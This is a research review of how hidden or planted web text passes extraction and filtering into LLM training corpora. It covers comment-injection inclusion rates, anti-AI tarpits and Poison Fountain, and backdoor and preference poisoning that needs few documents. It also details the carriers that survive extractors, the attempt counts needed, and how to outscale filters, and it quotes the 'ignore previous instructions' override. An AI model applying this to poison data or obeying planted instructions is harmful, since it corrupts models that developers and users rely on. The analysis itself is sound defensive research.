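In a made-up example, an article about a village library contains the visible sentence "The library opens at nine" and six hidden sentences about birds, each in a different carrier (the part of the page that holds the text). One is in an HTML comment and one is in the alt text of a photograph. The other four are paragraphs inside the article. The first has the "hidden" attribute, and the second has an inline display:none. A separate stylesheet turns the third white and moves the fourth off the screen, and neither has a class name that suggests it is hidden. All the sentences are placed among longer paragraphs so that extractors don't drop them just for being short.

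In the table, "d" marks a result stated directly in documentation or source code, and "i" marks one inferred from a description of how the tool works.

| Text and carrier | Tag stripping | jusText | Resiliparse, default | Resiliparse, main content | Trafilatura | Dripper | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The library opens at nine" (visible paragraph) | Keep (d) | Keep (d) | Keep (d) | Keep (d) | Keep (d) | Keep (d) | Article text is what all the tools are meant to keep |
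| "The heron is grey" (comment) | Drop (i) | Drop (i) | Drop (d) | Drop (d) | Drop (i) | Drop (i) | A comment is not part of the page's text |
| "The robin is red" (alt text) | Drop (i) | Drop (i) | Depends on version and settings (d) | Depends on version and settings (d) | Drop unless images are on (d) | Drop (i) | The text is inside a tag, as an attribute |
| "The raven is black" ("hidden" attribute) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Drop (i) | Drop (i) | Keep (i) | Only a tool that checks attributes can react |
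| "The canary is yellow" (inline display:none) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Drop (i) | Drop (i) | Keep (i) | Only a tool that checks inline styles can react |
| "The swan is white" (white text) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | The rule is in another file |
| "The parrot is green" (off-screen text) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | Keep (i) | The rule is in another file |

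Four of the six hidden sentences should get through tag stripping, jusText and Dripper, and at least four should get through Resiliparse's default mode. Trafilatura and Resiliparse's main-content mode should stop two of those four. The white sentence and the off-screen sentence should get through every tool in the table. MinerU-HTML should behave like Dripper, except perhaps with alt text. Dripper deletes the alt attribute from both the model's input and its own output, but Ma and colleagues describe MinerU-HTML's output as cut from the original HTML, which still contains the alt text.

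Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, published an invented council page about rubbish collections and planted six instructions for AI assistants in it. Five were hidden, one each in an HTML comment, alt text, a block with display:none, white text, and a one-pixel element. The sixth was a visible note. The comment and the alt text never reached his AI system, but the other four instructions arrived as ordinary page text. The assistants answered his question correctly and reported the instructions without following them.

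The result matches the tag-stripping column and is direct evidence that styling alone does not keep words out of extracted text. Saxton adds that hidden text had passed through every extractor he had tried, but he does not name them, so his account does not show whether Trafilatura or Resiliparse's main-content mode drops a block with display:none. He was also testing assistants that read a page live. Extraction for a training corpus is similar, but the page must then pass further filters.

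### The carriers people choose

People who plant text use some carriers more often than others, whereas the example weights them equally. Khodayari and colleagues collected 15,387 instructions, of which only 4,608 (30%) were in ordinary HTML elements, the carriers most likely to reach extracted text. The rest were in places such as headers and comments, which the tools discussed here usually leave out of the article text. Most of these instructions would therefore never have entered a training corpus as text, even though crawlers had stored the pages.

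Few of the instructions hidden with styling used methods that extractors can detect. Only 281 of the 2,703 used display:none, which tells the browser not to display an element. Even if all 281 rules had been inline, a test for display:none would have missed about 90% of the hidden instructions. Some extractors might have caught a few of the others through an attribute such as aria-hidden. Removing all display:none text would also delete useful content, such as the answers in a collapsed list of questions.

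Many of the people who planted these instructions put them in headers or structured data, which suggests they were not thinking about text extraction. Someone who wanted to influence a training corpus would have reason to put them elsewhere, so the 30% figure is weak evidence of how much a deliberate attempt would lose at this stage.

### How much the choice of extractor changes

An extractor also affects which pages stay in the dataset, because later filters work on its output. If one tool returns a clean article and another includes part of a menu, a quality classifier may accept the first version and reject the second. Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took the WARC files behind DCLM, extracted the text of the same pages with Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, and put each version through DCLM's filtering and deduplication. The quality classifier kept the top 11%.

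Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one and 39% in two or three. The difference was partly systematic, since on about a quarter of the web domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for 60% or more of those pages.

The 61% is a share of the three corpora combined, in which a page that all three contain counts only once. Within a single corpus, the share of pages found in neither of the others must average between about 34% and 44%. Deduplication also inflates the difference, because one pipeline may keep the first of two near-copies and another the second, and the two then count as different pages. Li and colleagues checked for this by deduplicating the combined corpus again, which removed only 7–8% of the tokens. Most of the difference therefore comes from something other than duplicates.

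The usual benchmarks hardly reflect any of this. In the smallest setting, Li and colleagues trained three models on the Resiliparse version and three on the Trafilatura version. The average scores were 28.3 and 28.6, a difference well within the variation between runs. A developer who compared only these scores would conclude that the extractors were interchangeable.

When an extractor consistently drops one kind of content, however, a model trained on its output can do worse on that content. Li and colleagues trained models on a mixture in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables, then asked them questions about tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's version scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for Trafilatura's and 1.6% for jusText's, which had lost most of the tables. A model trained without these added pages, but on twice as much text, scored 1.1%. The experiment concerned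 visible tables, so it applies to hidden text only by analogy, but it shows that extraction choices can affect what a model is able to do.

These results mean that finding a planted page in one corpus is weak evidence that another contains it, even if both started from the same crawl. Li and colleagues recommend that developers combine the pages that survive under different extractors, since this gave up to 71% more tokens than Resiliparse alone, or 58% after further deduplication, without lowering benchmark scores. They warn that wider coverage may also bring in more harmful or personal material.

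The same should hold for hidden text, because a page that fails under one extractor can still be included through either of the other two. When more than one version of a page survives, one of the two methods keeps the Resiliparse version if there is one. Resiliparse's main-content mode would remove some hidden elements from those pages. But the combined corpus also includes pages that survive only in jusText's version, and jusText does not appear to check whether text is visible.

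## What filtering lets into a training corpus

Extraction reduces a web page to plain text with a web address and a date. It removes the style rules that could show whether a given sentence was visible to a person, so the filters that run afterward can't use them. Because these filters mostly keep or discard whole documents, whether a hidden sentence that gets through extraction stays in the corpus depends largely on the rest of the page.

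### What each filter checks

A URL blocklist excludes sites that a developer doesn't want, such as spam and adult sites, but it doesn't remove a sentence planted on a respectable site.

Other filters apply simple rules about form. Many developers use a set that DeepMind published in 2021 with its Gopher model. These rules limit a document's length and its ratio of symbols to words. They also require the document to contain a few stopwords and most of its words to contain a letter. Related rules reject documents that repeat the same lines or phrases too often. C4's developers also dropped any line that did not end in a full stop or similar mark. These rules catch menus, tables of numbers and lists of keywords, but a hidden sentence in normal English satisfies all of them.

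For language identification, the Dolma 3 pipeline keeps a document only if a small classifier puts the probability of English above 0.65 and the text contains at least two stopwords, according to Graf and colleagues. The test depends on vocabulary and spelling, so nonsense made of English words can pass.

A quality classifier scores each document by how closely it resembles text that the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia or pages of educational value. The Dolma 3 pipeline sorts documents by topic, then applies a different minimum score to each.

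Deduplication removes exact and near copies, so if someone posts the same page at many addresses, normally only one copy remains. Document-level deduplication would probably miss a single sentence added to many different pages, because the sentence hardly changes how similar those pages are.

None of these filters checks whether a person could see the text, because the document no longer contains the information needed to tell. They don't check whether the text is true either, because developers have no affordable way to compare each claim in billions of documents with a source of facts. Developers use cheap signs of quality instead. Graf and colleagues add that nobody designed these filters to detect planted text.

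Some developers also screen for harmful content, which is easier to judge than truth, but the screening still makes many errors. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a safety classifier marked 4.7% of deduplicated documents as harmful. The researchers audited 975 documents it had rated severe and confirmed that rating for only 2.7%. They found 61% to be benign, including safety data sheets and source code.

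### Filters can multiply a page

Filtering also changes how much weight the surviving pages have. The corpus behind *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* repeats documents two to seven times to give the model more high-quality text. A hidden passage on a repeated page would be repeated too.

A classifier can also concentrate one kind of text by removing other kinds. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, tested this with questions from standard benchmarks, which sometimes leak onto the web. DCLM's classifier ranked these questions so highly that keeping only the top 5% of documents would make them about 20 times as common in the training data. The Gaperon developers' own classifier did not favour them. The questions were ordinary visible text, but either classifier would give the same words the same score if they came from a hidden paragraph.

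### An estimate for planted comments

Graf and colleagues made the most complete estimate of inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in the finished training corpus. They studied comments that visitors post below articles and on similar pages. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

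"Injectable" means an outsider can place text on the page. "Captured" means the text appears in the extractor's output, and "not filtered" means the document then passes every filter. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to pages that passed the earlier stages.

To estimate the first probability, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on stored copies of the pages instead of posting on the open web. They replaced existing comments in the copies with short question-and-answer pairs, then ran the copies through Resiliparse and the Dolma 3 filters. Resiliparse kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the documents with captured comments, 28.8% passed the rules about form, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed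 the quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three stages. Document-level deduplication made no difference.

The table applies these rates to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rules about form | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

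The overall probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which does not match its own stage figures.)

Most of the loss after extraction has little to do with the planted words. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the documents passed the filters, compared with 5.5% when planted comments replaced them, a difference they do not consider significant. Having a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the pipeline, did not significantly improve survival either. Both results make sense if filtering depends mainly on the article and its language, since a comment of about 40 words is a small part of most pages.

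### What the number of attempts counts

Earlier research found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider that feasible with automated posting.

The 190,000 figure counts crawled pages of every kind, including the 96.6% on which the researchers found no comments. Nobody would try to comment on a page without a comment section, and counting only pages with comments gives 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 placed comments. This smaller figure is closer to the work involved, because the larger one also reflects how rare suitable pages are in the crawl.

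The 6,300 figure still assumes that every comment is published and never deleted. Graf and colleagues detected comment sections in stored HTML, so they could not tell whether a site blocks automated posting or deletes spam. In an appendix to the paper, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. If the same share held for the main sample, the inclusion probability for someone without accounts would be about 0.03%, and they would need about 820,000 attempts across all pages to get 250 documents included. This correction is rough, because the appendix reports more pages with comments than the main analysis scanned in total.

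The sample also consists of pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. Paris and colleagues point out that no later filter can recover an address the crawler did not fetch, so a comment on such a page cannot be included.

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Reaching 0.13% would require someone to comment on every page with a comment section in the crawl, so the figure measures potential exposure rather than the scale of a likely attack. They tested only the Dolma 3 pipeline, and the rates could be quite different with other filters.

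### Why advertisements do not get through

Programmatic advertisements also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, and an advertiser can reach many sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl. In the stored HTML, 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders that a script fills when someone opens the page. Another 6.9% were unclassifiable, 0.15% held image banners, and none held a text advertisement.

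The result was similar when the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, which filled most of the ad slots. About 76% of the ads appeared in frames, which are separate documents from another site that the surrounding page cannot access. Another 5.6% of the slots contained text in the page itself, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two-thirds of this text was Google's suggested links, and the rest was stray program code.

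Browsers prevent pages from reading another site's frames for security and privacy, which also happens to keep advertising text in those frames out of the crawl. The finding does not cover sponsored articles, affiliate links or advertisements that the site's own server inserts, which can be part of the ordinary HTML.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers use a language model to paraphrase web pages into clean prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted material survives this step. They took documents that had passed all the filters, added four kinds of poison, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

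Rewriting almost eliminated artificial strings. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce nonsense survived in 1.2% of 257 documents, and word-for-word repetitions of a question survived in 1.0% of 310. In a test of harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase, the answers' content survived in 70.0% of 300 documents, but the trigger in only 6.7%. Without the trigger, the model has nothing to link the behaviour to, so a backdoor of this kind would mostly fail.

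Claims survived paraphrasing much better. A statement that one company is superior to another remained in 65.3% of 300 documents and kept its question-and-answer form in 34.3%. Because a paraphrase should preserve meaning, a model that paraphrases well will also preserve false claims. Paraphrasing may also make a claim harder to detect later, because the new wording no longer matches the source page.

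These passages stood in for visible comments. Hidden claims should survive at a similar rate, since the rewriting model receives only the extracted text. Hidden commands addressed to AI systems could in principle also redirect the rewriting model and change what goes into the corpus, because the model reads the page as part of a task. Graf and colleagues did not test this possibility.

### How the estimate would change for hidden text

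The 0.13% applies to comments that any reader of the page could see. For hidden text, the injectable and captured terms would change most.

A visitor can post a comment, but hiding a paragraph generally requires control over the page's HTML or styles. Accordingly, site operators wrote most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. A site's owner can put hidden text on every page, so the injectable share of pages would be 100% on that site and close to zero on most others. The number of pages the crawler fetches from that site would then limit how much hidden text it collects.

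Invisible characters are an exception, since ordinary users can post them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test with 130 such characters in posts on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub. The researchers recovered all 130 from the page source on every site. They did not test whether the characters survive a curation pipeline.

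Whether hidden text enters a corpus depends partly on how it is hidden and which extractor processes the page. Extractors probably drop nearly all HTML comments but keep most text hidden by styling. *ExpShield* (2024), which proposes hidden text as a way for site owners to protect their writing, notes that common parsing tools such as Beautiful Soup keep even text with `display:none`.

The filtering term should be about the same for hidden and visible text if the same words are in the same place on the page, because the filters have no information about visibility. But the 5.5% comes from a sample of pages in many languages, varying widely in quality. Text hidden on a well-written English site would be much more likely than average to get through.

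Hidden text may also stay on a page for years because nobody sees it, an advantage that the formula leaves out. Readers and moderators can notice a strange visible comment and have it removed.

### Pages made for crawlers

Some people already try to put bad text into training data, and they say so openly. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities about AI, identified the tools that members discuss, and traced the output of three of these tools towards training corpora.

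Poison Fountain is a web service that produces text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes writes its pages with a Markov chain, which chooses each word according to how often it followed the preceding words in a sample text. The text sounds plausible for a few words at a time but makes no sense as a whole. Iocaine's pages have titles, descriptions and links but no article.

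A site operator can set up these tools to serve the generated pages to suspected crawlers and the normal site to people. This is cloaking, so the generated text is hidden content in the sense used here. Some of the tools' developers also run them at public addresses, where anyone can read the pages. The text that Zhang and colleagues found in real crawls came from these public addresses.

### How wrong the text is

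In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, of which 98% were unique. Three researchers then checked a sample of 322 by hand for false facts, broken logic, and calls to nonexistent or misused software functions. They found at least one defect in 219 responses (68.0%). The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for prose.

The defects are easy to miss. One document fluently reports on a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. One piece of code is grammatically correct but does the opposite of what it should, storing nothing when there is a value to store.

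The researchers also gave the task to six language models. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. Three of the models found about the right overall rate of defects but flagged the wrong documents. A truth filter built with models like these would discard much good text and keep much of the bad.

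### What four pipelines kept

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the public text pipelines behind FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, and the public code pipeline behind StarCoder2. They ran the three tools' output through these pipelines, along with genuine material for comparison.

StarCoder2's filters remove near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. They kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Of the audited documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. However, StarCoder2's developers collected code from public repositories, not web pages, so Poison Fountain's code would reach such a corpus only if someone uploaded it to a public repository. A tool called Slopinator already automates the uploading.

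The results for text varied much more.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, based on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, based on web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

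FineWeb's pipeline removes considerably more of Poison Fountain's text than of genuine English web pages, while C4's removes about the same share of each. Of the raw web pages that passed language identification, 33.2% survived FineWeb's filters and 46.8% survived C4's. Poison Fountain's text seems to do better than genuine pages under both pipelines when all raw pages are counted, but that comparison is less fair because only 28.1% of them are in English.

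A single Gopher rule, that most words must contain a letter, accounts for 97.2% of FineWeb's removals of Poison Fountain's text, so FineWeb's better result has nothing to do with the errors in that text. Most of the text is in the style of technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and FineWeb's pipeline removes real documentation at an even higher rate. DCLM's low figures don't show that its pipeline can detect poison either, because it discards nearly everything, including almost 99% of documents that FineWeb's developers had accepted. When the researchers applied DCLM's quality classifier directly, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored high enough to stay, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

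Iocaine fails because its pages contain almost no extractable text. Trafilatura found main text in only 1 of 2,000 pages. Nepenthes text passes nearly all the Gopher quality rules because its word frequencies come from real prose, but each pipeline removes most of it at a later step.

### The effect of a full stop

FineWeb's filters passed 69.1% of the archived pages from a tarpit that a blogger had built with a Markov chain, a far higher share than for Nepenthes. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues copied the format of the tarpit's pages, filled them with their own Markov text, and changed one feature at a time.

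FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the tarpit pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop and 16.4% when it didn't, though the text was equally meaningless in both cases. Under C4's pipeline, the rate fell from 49.2% to 7.4% without the full stops, and DCLM's pipeline kept none of the pages either way. The large effect therefore depends on this page format and on the pipeline, and would not hold for tarpits in general.

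C4's pipeline still removed about half of the pages with full stops, because they contained words on its blocklist. The words came from Darwin's discussion of sexual selection in *The Descent of Man*, which the researchers had used as the basis for their generator.

### Poison with a known effect

No one has shown that Poison Fountain's output changes a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one on it. They therefore also tested three published attacks that do work, which target a review classifier, a code-completion model and a chatbot. The rates at which the poisoned documents and their clean originals survived filtering differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

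Filters stop some poisoned text. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of the study's crafted texts as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned documents that use ordinary prose to state the rule the model is supposed to learn. They expect little in such text to trigger filters, but they did not test this because they added their documents straight to FineWeb. The evidence suggests that filters offer some protection against odd strings and very little against fluent text.

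### What has reached real corpora

Zhang and colleagues looked for the tools' output in Common Crawl. They gathered 173 possible addresses from Reddit and narrowed these to eight that members had disclosed as serving generated pages. Three of the eight had output in the archive. Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from them between January and June 2026: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

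The other five addresses show how easily a page can miss the archive. One site blocked AI crawlers, one built its text with a script that Common Crawl does not run, and one returned only a "too many requests" error. Another served ordinary blog pages. Common Crawl had never recorded the last, an independent copy of Poison Fountain.

Besides the 564 documents, the researchers found another 4,353 from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The main count omits these because nobody had disclosed the sites on Reddit. Even the combined total is tiny next to the roughly two billion pages in a single crawl. The tools' own developers ran all the sites with confirmed output, so the count gives little indication of how often other site owners' traps end up in the archive.

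The researchers checked whether any of this text had entered FineWeb, a finished corpus that includes crawls up to June 2025. Of the addresses in the main count, only the Nepenthes site had pages in crawls that early. The team scanned more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those crawls and found one Nepenthes page. Its text mentions "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. Its capture time matches the Common Crawl record to the second.

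The rebuilt FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages. At that rate, it would keep about one of the 36 pages from the site in the two crawls, which matches the one page that the real pipeline kept. This suggests that the rebuilt pipeline behaves like the real one, although a single page is weak confirmation.

### Reasons for the traps, and objections

Operators of these tools want to make copying without permission expensive or useless. Many artists and writers object that AI companies use their work without consent, imitate their style and threaten their income. The usual response is to block AI crawlers, which more than a million customers of the network company Cloudflare had chosen to do by July 2025. Tarpits go further by wasting the crawler's time and bandwidth, and Poison Fountain aims to spoil the data the crawler collects.

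Tarpits can waste a crawler's time even if filters later delete every page. Zhang and colleagues crawled a local copy of the tarpit Iocaine and an ordinary site with pages of similar size. The crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests. Iocaine supplied more than four new addresses for each request, and 5,053 were still queued when the researchers stopped at 1,500 requests.

The main objection on Reddit is that poisoning does not work. In discussions that made testable claims, posters in 16 threads expected filters to remove the tools' output, and posters in 11 said it would pass. Posters in another four doubted that it reaches training corpora at all, while those in one claimed that it does. Poison Fountain's code passes filters easily but most tarpit text does not, so the measurements partly support both sides. The movement is also smaller than its publicity suggests. Only 4.6%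 of the actions against AI that the researchers identified involved data poisoning, and Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in its own Reddit community.

It is also unclear whether the harm would fall on the companies the operators are targeting. Every confirmed capture is in Common Crawl, which academic and open-source developers depend on, and outsiders cannot tell whether commercial crawlers have stored the same pages. If faulty code did change a model, the people who used the model to write software would be harmed first.

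### Hidden text in finished corpora

No published study appears to have measured how much hidden text a released training corpus contains. Khodayari and colleagues searched raw pages, before extraction and filtering. The Nepenthes page in FineWeb shows that text written to trap crawlers can reach a corpus, but that page was public and its text was visible.

The existing figures allow only a rough guess at how many planted instructions reach a finished corpus. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight in every million crawled pages. In their wider collection, about 30% of the instructions were in ordinary page elements, which extractors are likely to keep. If pages with such instructions pass the filters as often as others, two or three documents per million in the finished corpus would contain planted instructions. The true figure could be lower, since many of the instructions are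 copies of one another on near-identical pages, or higher, since the search missed unfamiliar wordings.

This guess covers only instructions, not hidden claims or ordinary hidden text such as menus. Researchers could measure hidden text directly in an open corpus by tracing a random sample of documents back to the exact archived pages, as Zhang and colleagues did with their FineWeb document, and looking for hidden elements in the HTML. They would still miss text hidden by separate style files.

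## What poisoned web text does to a trained model

Planted text that gets through extraction and filtering becomes part of the text a model learns to predict. Researchers test its effects by adding plain text directly to a corpus and training models on it. Their results should also apply to hidden text, however it was hidden, because a concealed paragraph and a visible one with the same words are identical by the time a model trains on them.

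### How repetition changes the weights

Training proceeds in small steps. Each step uses one batch of text and moves every weight slightly in the direction, called the gradient, that makes the tokens in that batch more likely. The open Pythia models each went through 143,000 steps, and a single document is normally used in only one of them. The document's effect lasts only if many other documents move the weights the same way and few move them back.

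A small calculation shows why the trigger matters. Suppose that a certain context, such as a question about kettles, occurs n times in the corpus, and that a planted answer follows it k times. If the model could handle this context separately from all others, its contribution to the loss would be

−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the planted answer. This is smallest when p = k/n. If 250 of 100,000 such questions have the planted answer, p is 0.25%, and the model would almost never give it. If the planted text instead follows a made-up word that occurs nowhere else, k equals n and p rises towards 1, however large the rest of the corpus is. A real model shares its weights between contexts, so k/n is only a rough guide. It also gives only the end point of training, and how close the model gets to it depends on how often it meets the pair.

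A single hidden line that tells AI systems to ignore their previous instructions is poorly suited to poisoning a model, because it contributes only one small update to the weights and its wording is not rare, since tutorials and news articles quote it. To learn from examples to obey the line, the model would need many documents in which an obedient response follows it, but on a web page it is presumably followed by the rest of the page's text. Copying the line widely would not fix this, because deduplication would remove many of the copies and the others would probably still lack the response.

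### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents a simple backdoor needs. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing, so the largest models read 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

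The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test the finished models, the researchers gave them 300 openings of other texts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what the models wrote. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, as in gibberish. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

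With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor was about as strong in the largest model, even though the poisoned share was 22 times smaller. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

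A second experiment tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. The team resumed training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

The number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor also depended somewhat on how tightly the researchers packed them. When a batch contained many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total. In an extreme case where all the text was poisoned, the backdoor became strong after four batches of 1,024 examples, or about 4,000. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text, and that examples in the same step are partly wasted. The figure of 250 documents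 is therefore the result for one behaviour and one way of spacing the documents. Text planted across the web would be spread out, as in the main experiment.

The researchers chose gibberish and language switching partly because they could measure both without further training. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, and say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic assistant training. In its post about the study, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". According to a passage of the post reproduced in Briefly's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents*, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

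In a further experiment that did involve harmful behaviour, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on examples in which it answered dangerous requests only if a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. But this attack requires access to developers' fine-tuning data, which someone who plants text on web pages does not normally have.

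### Claims without a trigger

A planted claim can affect anyone who asks about its subject, whereas a backdoor affects only people whose input contains the trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested planted claims in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from invented conversations. In these, an assistant always preferred one of two competing products, or got a simple comparison wrong, such as which of two mountains is taller. There were 50 pairs of each kind. When asked new questions about the same pairs, the finished assistants consistently favoured the planted answers.

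Graf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three of the product pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured the first company, put 40 in the training corpus, and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often a model gave the answer favouring the first company a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference.

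Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 52.5% without planted text and 71.5% when planted text made up 0.1% of its training tokens, an increase of 19.0 points. The increase was 18.7 points at 0.01% and 11.2 points at 0.001%. The format of the planted text made little difference. Exchanges without question and answer labels, which would look natural in a comment section, raised the score by 18.2 points at the highest rate.

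At these rates, the corpus repeats each exchange many times. The model read about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 52 million. If each exchange has about 50 tokens, the corpus contained roughly a million copies, or 26,000 of each of the 40. Even the lowest rate implies about 10,000 copies. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured for comments, someone would have to publish about 260,000 comments to get 10,000 into the corpus, if deduplication removed none.

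### A number of documents or a share of the corpus

Before 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of poison as a percentage, which makes large corpora look safe. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.1% is 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents would make up 0.000007% of it. If the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their percentage, a larger corpus doesn't protect a model by diluting the poison. It may increase the risk, because a developer who collects more pages gives outsiders more places to plant text.

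Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because all their models read the same amount of text. Graf and colleagues stated their poison as a percentage but gave larger models more text, so their results allow a comparison. The table pairs models that read similar amounts of planted text at rates that differ tenfold. Every model read 40 tokens per parameter, and the token counts are calculated from that ratio.

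| Model size (parameters) | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Increase in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

The increase follows the amount of planted text much more closely than its share of the training data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues and extends their pattern to claims. A likely reason is that few web pages compare Citroën with Renault directly, so the planted comparisons have little competition, much like text after a rare trigger. A claim about a widely discussed subject would have more competition. Zhang and colleagues shifted answers to well-known factual questions, but they used about 100 million tokens of planted text to cover all their pairs.

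The models in each pair also differ in size, which weakens the comparison. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own results, though they also varied the amount of text at two fixed model sizes and found little difference.

Their test covered only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, and developers often use far more. Zhang and colleagues describe their 100 billion tokens as 5% of the full training data of the OLMo models they copied. That means the full run of the 7-billion-parameter model used nearly 300 tokens per parameter. It is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough at that ratio.

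Neither the number of planted documents nor their percentage of the corpus measures the whole risk. The 250 documents must be in the finished corpus, so the effort needed to plant them also depends on the probability that each is included. The difference between the two measures still matters a great deal to a developer. A filter that removes 99% of planted documents seems effective if an attack requires a certain percentage of the corpus, but if it requires a fixed number of documents, an attacker can get around the filter by planting a hundred times as many.

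### Teaching a model text that is not in the corpus

*Winter Soldier* shows that a model can learn a response to a prompt even when neither is in the training corpus. A developer who searches the corpus for suspicious triggers, or for the behaviour they produce, can therefore miss the poisoning. The method, called indirect data poisoning, was meant to help dataset owners find out whether someone had trained a model on their data without permission.

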